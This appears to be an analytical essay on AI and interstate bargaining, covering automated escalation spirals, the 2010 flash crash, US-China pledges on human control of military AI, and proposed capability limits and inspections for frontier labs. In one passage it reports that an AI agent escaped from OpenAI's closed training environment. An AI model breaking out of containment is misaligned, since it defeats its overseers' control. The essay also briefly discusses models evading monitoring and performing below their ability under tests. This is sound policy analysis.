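Kokotajlo had in mind agents that can rewrite themselves so that they cannot change their minds. Governments can seldom bind themselves that firmly. A legislature usually takes weeks or months to bind its negotiators, which gives a rival time to notice. Secrets also get out. In 1921, American codebreakers learned how far Japan's delegates could retreat by reading their messages. Leaders also care how a threat came about, and may refuse to reward it even when conceding would do less harm.

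States can usually find a way to back down, too. Schelling listed public opinion and legal limits as ways governments bind themselves, but noted that nobody is entirely sure how strong such commitments are. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, cite the Turkish president's public stand over Finland and Sweden's bids to join NATO, which experts read as an attempt to extract concessions. The stand caused delay, but Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024.

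These differences make accidental collisions less likely, but they do not stop states from racing. Crawford's model suggests that when commitments are weak, both sides have reason to attempt them, hoping that only the other will have to back down. States would then often take hard positions but seldom end up stuck. If AI made commitments firmer without making negotiators' demands more modest, deadlock could quickly become more common. Raising each side's chance of holding its position from 30 to 70 percent would raise the chance of deadlock from 9 to 49 percent. Very firm commitments can also make modest demands stable, but neither side can count on the other to make modest demands.

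The danger grows with the number of states. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, three or more parties each declare a minimum share before every round of talks, and each declaration may fail to bind. If the rules require unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which all parties make extreme demands and hope that the others' commitments fail. A deal is then possible only when at most one commitment holds. If each commitment has a 50% chance of holding, three parties can reach a deal in half of all rounds, but ten parties can do so in only about one in 93.

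In this model, the delay disappears if a deal needs the agreement of all but one of the parties. Whoever proposes a deal can leave out the most demanding party, so the parties compete to ask for less. An organization can use such a rule for its budget, but other states cannot vote a country into a treaty that it refuses to sign.

The argument about self-modifying agents therefore applies to states mainly when they deliberately give up their slowness and flexibility, either by giving an AI delegate limits that nobody can change or by automating a response. Kokotajlo's account would fit states better if many of them did this at once.

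Schelling suggested that two sides who feared a stalemate might agree to negotiate in secret, so that neither could stake its reputation on a public demand. Secrecy would make automated commitments more dangerous, because a rival has to learn of them in time. Governments could instead agree to announce each automated commitment before it takes effect. In the 30-day crisis above, three days' notice would be too short. B could announce its commitment almost three days after A, before it had confirmed A's. A would then need three more days to confirm B's, and its own commitment would take effect before it could do so. Six days' notice would let each state confirm the other's commitment while both could still withdraw. They would still have to settle which of them should withdraw, and the state that announced first would probably insist that the other do so.

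## How fast automated responses can lock in escalation

Two states, A and B, can announce their automated commitments well in advance, make no incompatible demands, and still end up in a war that neither wanted. If A's response to B meets one of B's triggers, and B's response then meets one of A's, the two systems can keep escalating without anyone deciding to escalate.

### Over-reaction and speed

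Suppose 0 stands for peace and 100 for war. In each round, each side's move is 10 plus *k* times the other side's last move. The 10 is what each side does out of general mistrust, such as sending patrols, and *k* is how strongly it reacts to the other. Neither has done anything before the first round, so both start at 10.

| Round | Each side's move if *k* = 0.8 | Each side's move if *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
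| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 |
| 4 | 30 | 46 |
| 6 | 37 | 77 |
| 8 | 42 | 114 |
| 20 | 49 | 573 |

When *k* is 0.8, each increase is smaller than the one before, and both sides settle at 50, because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. When *k* is 1.1, the increases keep growing and both sides pass 100 on the eighth round. Passing 100 takes eight days at one round a day, or eight minutes at one round a minute.

The first danger here is over-reaction, and speed does not cause it. Two systems with a *k* of 0.8, responding at one round a minute, would be close to 50 within 20 minutes and stay there. Two slow systems with a *k* of 1.1 would still reach war if nobody stepped in.

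The second danger is that fast systems leave no time to correct an over-reaction. Suppose leaders need six hours to see what is happening and cut *k* from 1.1 to 0.8. At one round a day, they could do this after the fourth round, when both sides are at 46, and neither side would ever pass 50. At one round a minute, they would be almost six hours too late. But extra time helps only if leaders use it well. Europe's governments, for example, had more than a month between the assassination in Sarajevo and the general war of 1914.

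A *k* below 1 can also be dangerous. If it is 0.95, the moves would level off only at 200, and both sides pass 100 on the fourteenth round. But restraint by one side can be enough to prevent a war. If A's *k* is 1.1 and B's is 0.5, A settles at about 47 and B at about 33. B avoids the war but ends up in the weaker position, and its reputation for mild responses might encourage A to push it again. States that want to deter their rivals therefore have a reason to choose a high *k*.

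### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems have driven each other to extremes in financial markets. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, examines the best-known case.

At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of large American companies. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second. They soon began to sell, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster even as the price collapsed.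 The contract's price fell more than 5 percent in about four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came forward, and the price began to recover shortly after trading resumed. Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' systems had stopped trading, and with so few offers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. The exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

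Over-reaction and speed both contributed to the crash. Within the previous year, the same company had sold as many contracts in a single day, but it had used human traders along with programs that took account of price and time, and the sale took more than five hours. The May 6 sale took about 20 minutes because the program ignored the price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, but that their reaction to the selling made it worse.

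Somebody may also have provoked the systems on purpose. In 2015, American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he planned to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. A third state that wanted A and B to fight could try to feed their systems false signals.

Regulators responded to the crash with more circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically after a large price move. States would find these hard to copy because nobody has the power to stop all governments at once, as an exchange can stop its traders. The five-second pause worked because outside buyers saw a bargain and stepped in, whereas outsiders who join a war usually take a side. States also couldn't undo a missile strike the way the exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterward.

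### Machines that miss a step down

The idea of a "flash war", a military version of the flash crash, appears in much of the writing on AI and deterrence. RAND, an American research organization, made an early attempt to explore it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The study used a wargame of a conventional conflict in which people commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

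The players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, which is a form of tying hands. The report suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at reading human signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

The last of these points could matter most. Suppose A and B have settled at 50 with a *k* of 0.8 when an accident pushes one of A's moves to 90. B answers with 82, A answers that with about 76, and the disturbance shrinks by a fifth each round. After ten rounds, both sides are within five points of 50. But suppose each system responds to the highest move the other has ever made, because it does not register when the other steps down. B then stays at 82 and A at about 76 for good, even though neither system over-reacts by the earlier standard.

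RAND called its work exploratory, and a single wargame cannot show how often such escalation would happen. The wargame also predates today's language models, which can read diplomatic messages but may not respond well to them. The models in Payne's crises rarely de-escalated or told an opponent about an accident.

### Reasons to doubt the danger

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) assesses how far AI threatens the nuclear balance. Horowitz, who worked on new military technology at the US Department of Defense from 2022 to 2024, uses "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, so war happens only if someone deliberately chooses it.

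He describes several ways AI could weaken this. An enemy could try to fool early-warning programs. Better surveillance might reveal the mobile missiles and submarines that a state relies on to retaliate. Leaders might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or bombers. Fast conventional fighting could also lead governments to launch on warning, or to authorize commanders in advance to launch, for fear of losing before they could decide.

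Horowitz doubts that these dangers are as great as many writers suggest. To destroy a rival's mobile missiles, an attacker would have to track them all at once, pass their positions to its forces, and hit them before they moved. Underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and following submarines reliably would take a huge number of sensors. For decades, governments have planned for the use of nuclear weapons in a losing conventional war. Above all, militaries want weapons that work and that they control, so they have strong reasons to test AI carefully and keep people in charge.

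He also points out that AI could give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need ten of them to confirm the launch, leaders have 20 minutes to decide. If AI cut the confirmation to two minutes, they would have 28. Faster detection therefore helps in a crisis by giving leaders more time to decide, which faster automatic responses take away.

Horowitz expects the risk to change as people gain experience. They may trust a new system too much at first, then too little after accidents, and so fail to use a program that could have caught a false alarm. With time, their expectations should come closer to what the system can do. The most dangerous period is when governments are enthusiastic enough to deploy programs that are still unreliable.

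Governments that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike are also likely to be more tempted to automate. Horowitz names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as examples. Automation might also tempt autocrats who fear their officers would disobey an order to launch.

Horowitz's argument is persuasive about one military choosing one system, but less so about two systems interacting. A can test its own system thoroughly, but whether a spiral starts depends on the product of the two *k* values, and A does not know B's. If A's *k* is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, A settles at about 35. If B's is 1.2, the moves keep growing, even though A's system is the same one that passed its tests. He also grants that his doubts about surveillance depend on AI and related technologies not advancing faster than most experts assumed.

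He acknowledges that nobody has enough evidence to settle the question. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that not knowing a rival's algorithms raised the risk of escalation only once fighting had begun. If that holds more widely, automated systems are more likely to turn a small war into a large one than to start a war in peacetime.

### Ways to break the loop

The most common proposal is to require a person to approve each response, which slows the exchange. If approval takes ten minutes, eight rounds take 80 minutes instead of eight minutes. But a delay does not reduce *k*, so the officer also has to refuse some of what the machine recommends. If the officer has a 50 percent chance of stopping each excessive response, all eight get through only 0.4 percent of the time. If the officer nearly always defers and that chance is 5 percent, all eight get through 66 percent of the time.

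People tend to defer to automated systems. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which participants did a monitoring task worse with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than with no aid. They missed events that the aid had not pointed out, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. His own research with Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI were especially likely to trust it too much. Training can help, but not when an officer has one minute to judge a missile warning and no way to check it.

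States could instead build pauses into the triggers. Suppose both systems stop for an hour once a move passes 30. With a *k* of 1.1, they stop on the third round. If nobody changes anything during the hour, the systems resume and pass 100 five rounds later, so the pause is useful only if leaders use it to talk or to lower *k*.

A pause can work even if only one side adopts it. If A holds its move at 33, B's system goes to 46 and then stops because it has nothing new to respond to. But a real rival might use the hour to attack, and a state that believes missiles are on their way will not want to wait. Pauses are therefore easier to accept for tariffs than for air defenses.

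Leaders could use a hotline to explain that a strike was an accident, but a state that had struck deliberately would say the same thing. Horowitz notes that accidents are particularly hard to prove when software is involved. The call would also have to get through within eight minutes, which is unlikely unless the systems have already paused. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The two sides would share information about these systems before a crisis, so that a later explanation would be easier to believe. He thinks that the naval agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and that a new one would work best in peacetime.

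An automated commitment with an expiry date would lapse unless leaders renewed it. To stop a fast exchange, the expiry would have to depend on the number of responses as well as on time. At one round a minute, an order that lasts for a day would allow 1,440 rounds, while an order that allows six responses would stop the spiral at 77. But a rival could provoke six small responses and then attack, which gives a state one more reason to omit such a limit.

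### What the United States and China have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The United States said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. In September 2024, China declined to sign a legally non-binding declaration on human control that came out of a summit in Seoul, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had agreed on this, according to Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

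In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, which they decided to call "super intelligence". They also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, which is the closest thing the two countries have to a hotline for AI accidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

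The day after the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a broader pledge on CNBC. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that super intelligence makes, and that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

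Bessent's pledge is broader than the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. He spoke first of "any" military decision and then of "major" actions. If a major action is one above 60 in the example, two machines with a *k* of 1.1 could make their first four moves on their own. A person would first have to decide whether to go from 46 to 61, facing a rival that had just escalated equally fast. The word "involved" is just as unclear. It could describe a president who weighs the evidence, an officer who turns a key when a light comes on, or a general who approved the trigger a year earlier.

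A promise that nobody can check is hard to trust. It could still do some good, as messages did in Chupilkin's games, because both countries want to avoid a war that neither chose. But neither government can see how much autonomy the other's weapons have, and each may sincerely believe it is keeping a promise that the other thinks it has broken. A clearer pledge would need to specify which actions count as major, what the person has to decide, and how long the machine must wait for an answer. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

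## Effects on agreements to govern advanced AI

Trump and Xi's pledges concern what armies may let AI do. A more ambitious agreement would limit how capable AI systems may become and let each side check that the other was complying. No two states have such an agreement yet, but governments have started to talk about AI, and companies have proposed limits in enough detail to show where a deal might fail. Both sides could also use AI to negotiate the limits on it.

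### What governments and companies have offered

Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that Trump and Xi had already discussed AI guardrails that year and signed nothing. The visit produced an AI dialogue, an incident channel and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

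A treaty that capped "super intelligence" would need to define the term, though what it is called matters little for a hotline. At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

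The summit also covered tariffs and farm purchases, and shortly before it the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Negotiating several issues together could help, because the United States might, for example, relax its chip limits in return for inspections. But chip limits are also a way to slow China without its consent, and a government that thinks they are working has less need for a treaty.

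The more specific proposals have come from companies. In a September essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI do what people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reports that he called for such limits in November. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold.

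Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). Without a specific limit or anyone to check compliance, the proposal is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept restraint. OpenAI's conduct is somewhat better evidence. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. A lab that cared only about winning would have been less willing to pause, although OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop after an accident.

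If American labs paused and Chinese labs did not, the United States would lose some of its lead, so the US government has a reason to want any limits to bind China too. OpenAI expects models developed around the world, including open ones, to keep getting closer to today's frontier. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

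### A limit that is easy to get around

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Its remaining error is called the pretraining loss, and perplexity is another way to express it. Lower is better for both. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing them well.

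Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to work on shared measures, and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report the scores that show this:

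| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also argues that a lab could easily game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker. He adds that limiting only pretraining would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

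On the second point, a state under a capability limit wants to look weaker than it is, which is the reverse of the usual bluff. In the dispute over the port, B wanted to look stronger than it was, and A could ask it to prove its strength. Test results show only the least that an AI system can do, because a system can easily perform below its ability but not above it. To prove that it had nothing better, a state would have to let inspectors see much more of its work.

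Besides computing power, Kaplan would track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. A treaty that covered only training runs of at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource in AI research.

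OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, so each has reason to prefer a measure that restrains the other more than itself. States would have the same motive. A country with plenty of chips would prefer limits on something else, and an AI adviser could quickly find which of a hundred plausible measures suited the country best. As with the two rules for dividing the river, both sides could then defend incompatible demands in good faith.

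A proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies less on a single score. After training a new model, a lab would wait for some time before building stronger AI with internal models that could advance the frontier. Inspectors would have to find out what the lab's models were doing each day, which requires much more access than a test does.

### When one side is about to pull ahead

Even with a perfect measure, a deal could fail because one side expected the other to become too strong to be held to its terms. Powell found this commitment problem behind many wars, and it could be unusually severe with AI if a lead in research grew quickly.

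Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100 now and 400 over the whole future, for a total of 500. A is about to build a much more capable AI. If they fight now, each has a 50 percent chance of winning everything from then on. If they fight after A has built it, B's chance is 20 percent. Each side loses 10 in a fight, whenever it happens.

If B acts now, it expects half of 500, minus 10, which is 240. If B waits, A will later have to offer it only what B would then expect from a fight, which is 20 percent of 400, minus 10, or 70. Even if A hands B all 100 today, B ends up with 170. If B were lucky enough to capture the whole saving from avoiding the later fight, it would have 190, still less than 240.

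A does not want this fight either. Like B, it expects 240 from fighting now, so both would be better off with any division of the 500 that gave B between 240 and 260. Both know this, but B cannot trust A to honor such a deal once A is stronger.

Careful drafting can reduce the problem by giving B more today. If B gets 50 today, it needs a promise of 190 later to reach 240, and A could later use its strength to take back 120 of that. If B gets all 100 today, it needs only 140 later, and A could take back 70. No draft can reduce that 70 further, even if an AI searches ten million versions of the treaty, because A has nothing more to hand over today.

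An enforceable promise would solve this problem. A would do better to keep its promise if it would lose more than 70 by breaking it. For example, A could leave assets worth 80 with a third country that would pass them to B if A cheated. But the third country would have to be able to refuse to return the assets to A even after A had become stronger, and few countries may be able to do that if AI confers as large an advantage as some people expect.

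The other solution is pacing, or slowing the shift in power. Suppose B's chance of winning fell only to 40 percent. If A gave B everything today, waiting would be worth 100 + 160 − 10 = 250 to B, so B could accept 90 today and wait. Pacing can work even if B ends up just as weak as it would without pacing. Suppose B's chance falls from 50 to 20 percent in three equal steps, with time to bargain before each one. A can then keep the peace by giving B roughly 90 of the first period's 100, 80 of the second's and 70 of the third's. Each time, A does about 20 better than it would by fighting.

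The proposals from Pachocki and Amodei are mainly meant to keep AI safe, but limits like theirs could also reduce the pressure on a weaker state to act early. A would have a motive to break the limits in secret, but going in steps could let inspectors discover a violation while B still had a 40 percent chance of winning and could respond.

Real governments would not know any of these numbers, because nobody can say how far a lead in AI would improve a state's chances in a war or how long the lead would last. This uncertainty could help prevent war. Suppose A and B know that one of them will pull ahead but think each is equally likely to do so. If they split the present evenly, each gets 50 now and an even chance of 330 or 70 later. Each then expects 250 in total, compared with 240 from fighting. Neither has a reason to attack until it becomes clear who will be ahead, and before then both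 might accept limits on whichever state takes the lead.

### The case for AI diplomacy

Advocates of AI tools for coordination imagine that each government would explain its aims to its own AI delegate. The delegates would negotiate through a neutral system that could receive confidential information from each side without disclosing it, and would bring proposals and questions back to their governments. Another system could monitor the agreement, and a cheap automated arbitrator could settle disputes and release money held in escrow. Advocates argue that without better coordination, competition will push AI developers to race even if they would all prefer to be careful.

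Negotiating AI could help governments find terms for an agreement on advanced AI. A treaty with ten terms and five options for each has almost ten million possible versions. One government might care most about where inspectors can go and another about how soon the limits expire, and a system that knew this could find a trade that tired delegates would miss. In Cosentino and colleagues' car sales, language models learned each other's priorities but still failed to trade on them well, which is the main evidence against expecting this soon. Better training may fix that. A neutral system would also have to cope with governments that lie to it. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that lying can sometimes benefit a party under any mediator. Advocates of neutral systems concede this and try to make lying less useful or harder to plan. They also accept that the security needed for such high stakes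 does not exist yet, and suggest starting with minor disputes.

AI tools could also prevent misjudgements. If B wrongly believed that A was months from a decisive lead, an accurate forecast might stop B from attacking. But an accurate forecast can also cause a war when the truth is alarming. In the power-shift example, suppose B is unsure whether A's breakthrough will happen at all, and A offers it all 100 today. B should wait if it puts the chance of the breakthrough below about 42 percent. A forecast that correctly raised B's estimate from 30 to 60 percent would lead it to attack. Similarly, a forecast that showed which of two equal rivals would win would end the period in which neither had a reason to attack.

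The case for AI in monitoring is stronger. Suppose a state would gain 70 by secretly exceeding a limit and would lose 130 if inspectors caught it. Cheating is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of being caught is below 35 percent. Inspectors who can visit only one site in five, chosen at random, have a 20 percent chance of finding a single hidden project. If software raised that chance to 40 percent by comparing electricity use, chip shipments and satellite images, cheating would no longer be worthwhile. The software would only need to help inspectors choose where to look, even if it was not reliable enough to prove a violation.

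In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. It also plans to embed outside evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. States could adopt the same measures, but a company that invites evaluators can choose people it trusts, whereas a treaty might require it to admit people who answer to a rival government.

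### What an inspector can learn

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to open AI research to outside scrutiny without giving away the research itself. For the assessment, METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

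If an American company worries this much about what its competitors could read in a public report, a government would worry more about a rival's inspectors reading the original files. AI adds to this worry because it can extract more from an inspection. A human inspector who walks through a data center might remember a few useful details, but an AI that examined the center's logs could work out how a lab trained its models, including things the lab did not realize it had revealed. Suppose a treaty is worth 20 to B. B will sign if inspections reveal secrets worth 5, but will refuse if the other side's AI can extract secrets worth 25 from the same inspections, even if B never intended to cheat.

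Inspectors could limit this by revealing less. Both sides might agree on an AI inspector that reads everything inside a sealed facility and reports only whether the limit has been kept. A monthly yes-or-no answer would reveal little about training methods. Agreeing on the inspector would be hard, because the side that built it could have hidden a way to extract more information, and the side hosting it could try to feed it false files. A weaker version based on the METR arrangement may be easier to adopt. A body that both sides accept would see most of the evidence and publish its conclusions with a description of what it had to leave out, though a rival would have to take some of those conclusions on trust.

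A state might also avoid talks because it expects to be out-negotiated. A side that knows its opponent's limits can take nearly all the gains from a deal. Suppose a treaty would bring states A and B combined gains of 40, but B must reveal secrets worth 8 to take part in serious talks. If B expects half the gains, it comes out 12 ahead. If A's AI negotiator is so good that B expects only a tenth, B would gain 4 and lose 8, so it stays out of the talks and neither state gains anything.

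A therefore has some reason to limit its advantage. It could offer B a fixed share of the gains before the talks begin, or let both sides use the same tools. AI could also help the weaker side catch up, because a small foreign ministry that could never afford a team of arms control lawyers can buy a good model. And B can always refuse to ratify a draft. These replies are persuasive if B can tell a bad treaty from a good one, but less so if it depends on a rival's technology to read the draft or has revealed its secrets before deciding to leave.

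### Sabotage and pressure to cooperate

A state that does not trust a treaty could threaten to wreck its rival's AI projects instead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the effort, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

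In the power-shift example, sabotage is a less destructive way for B to act now. The ability to sabotage could also make it safe for B to wait, because B's chances would never fall to 20 percent if it could always break A's system. But this holds only while sabotage still works. If A's new AI were also good at defending A's networks, B would again have to act before A finished building it.

Like any other threat, a threat of sabotage works only if the target expects complying to make the punishment less likely. Suppose state B threatens to sabotage state A's AI development unless A stops at an agreed limit. If A would lose 100 from sabotage and 40 from stopping, it will stop only if that cuts the chance of sabotage by more than 40 percentage points. But B may be unable to tell a lab that has stopped from one that is carrying on in secret, so A may expect sabotage either way and carry on.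 Monitoring would help both the threat and the treaty to work, because B could see when to hold back.

Tying monitoring to sabotage creates a separate danger, because a false alarm could lead a government to attack a harmless data center. If software checks 300 data centers every month and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, it will flag three harmless ones a month. Sending inspectors to one of these sites would waste a few days, but a cyberattack on a site used for weather forecasting might start a conflict, and it couldn't be undone once the mistake was discovered.

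In *Coercive Cooperation*, Eric Drexler, who writes about the long-term effects of technology, argues for a different kind of pressure, in which a state presses its rival to accept an arrangement that benefits them both. He assigns each state a payoff of 95 if they cooperate on defensive security. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 100 and its rival loses 100. If both try, each faces a gamble between those extremes. Drexler thinks states overlook cooperation mainly because they believe it is impossible, and that advanced AI could make it possible by designing strong defenses and checking that each side's weapons were defensive.

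On these numbers, a state that was certain its rival would cooperate would gain 5 by trying to dominate it. Inspections could remove that temptation. Suppose a rival that detects the attempt joins the race, and the race is an even gamble worth nothing on average. Then trying to dominate is worth less than the 95 from cooperating once the chance of detection exceeds 5 percent. But if a state valued shared security at only 60, the chance of detection would have to exceed 40 percent. Drexler acknowledges that his small gap between 95 and 100 may understate how much some states would value crushing an adversary or recovering lost territory. The value he puts on cooperation also depends on defenses that nobody has yet built.

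Drexler would rely on warnings more than threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling. A state making a threat promises to do something it might later not want to do, whereas a warning points out what will happen anyway, such as the risk that an arms race ends in national destruction. Warnings are less provocative and need no automated launch system to make them believable. Drexler would support them with open analysis that anyone could check, and would welcome the same pressure from the other side.

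The weak point of the proposal is how state A should interpret a refusal by state B. Drexler suggests that if B understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it, this signals possible hostile intent, and A would naturally prepare for war. But B might have refused because it distrusted the inspectors, thought the terms favored A, or believed its own experts, who said the defenses would not work. A would find it hard to distinguish these reasons from hostile intent. If A armed in response to an honest objection, it could start a spiral of escalation. A also has a strong incentive to describe its preferred terms as mutually beneficial, and an AI that writes persuasive analysis would help it make that case.

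### Three ways the tools could be shared

The effect of negotiating AI on an agreement depends on who has it and what they use it for. The table covers whether the two sides would reach a deal, how they would divide the gains, and whether the deal would last. Nobody has tested AI tools in negotiations between states over AI, so every entry is an inference from bargaining theory and experiments on other kinds of bargaining.

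| Situation | Chance of a deal | Division of the gains | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have similar tools | Somewhat higher, unless they race to commit first | Close to what it would be without AI | Little change |
| One side is well ahead | Lower if the weaker side can stay away; higher if it cannot | Shifts toward the side that is ahead | Lower |
| Both sides use the tools mainly for monitoring | Higher if inspections reveal little else | Little change | Higher |

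If two states have similar negotiating AI, both can search through more packages of terms and check each other's claims, which should help them find a deal if one exists. But both can also bluff better and commit themselves faster, so the net gain may be small. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between models from the same company, models of similar strength split the gains more evenly than unequal ones, which offers some support for expecting an even division between the states. Similar tools change little about how long an agreement lasts, because a better negotiator does not stop either side from breaking its word when power shifts.

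The entries for one side being well ahead are more worrying for AI than for trade. The state with the best AI would probably also have the best AI negotiator and be about to gain power. The weaker state would then need a deal the most and have the most reason to fear the talks. If it had to negotiate anyway, the stronger state might quickly get an agreement on very favorable terms. That agreement could be fragile, because the weaker state would look for chances to cheat or renegotiate, and the stronger state would need the agreement less each year. A leading state that wanted a lasting treaty would have to give up some of its bargaining advantage early, while its promises were still somewhat credible.

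Monitoring is the most promising use because it addresses the commitment problem, which negotiating skill does not. DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments support the higher durability shown in the table. When detection and punishment were certain, even an agent tuned to profit from betrayal rarely betrayed others. But an AI lab is much easier to hide than a move in a board game. Monitoring also cannot preserve a treaty if the side that detects a violation has become too weak to respond. It would have to be combined with pacing or with penalties that a stronger state could not escape.

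States may find it hard to keep to the third situation. Software that searches a lab's logs for violations can also search them for research secrets, and a satellite system that finds hidden data centers also finds targets for sabotage. States would therefore also need to check any promise to use the tools only for monitoring. They could most easily start by sharing information that reveals little about how a lab trains its models, such as the locations and electricity use of large data centers. This information would not reveal how capable a model was, and Anthropic's smaller training runs show how much it could miss. But each side would risk little by sharing it, and would learn whether the other side's first declarations were true.
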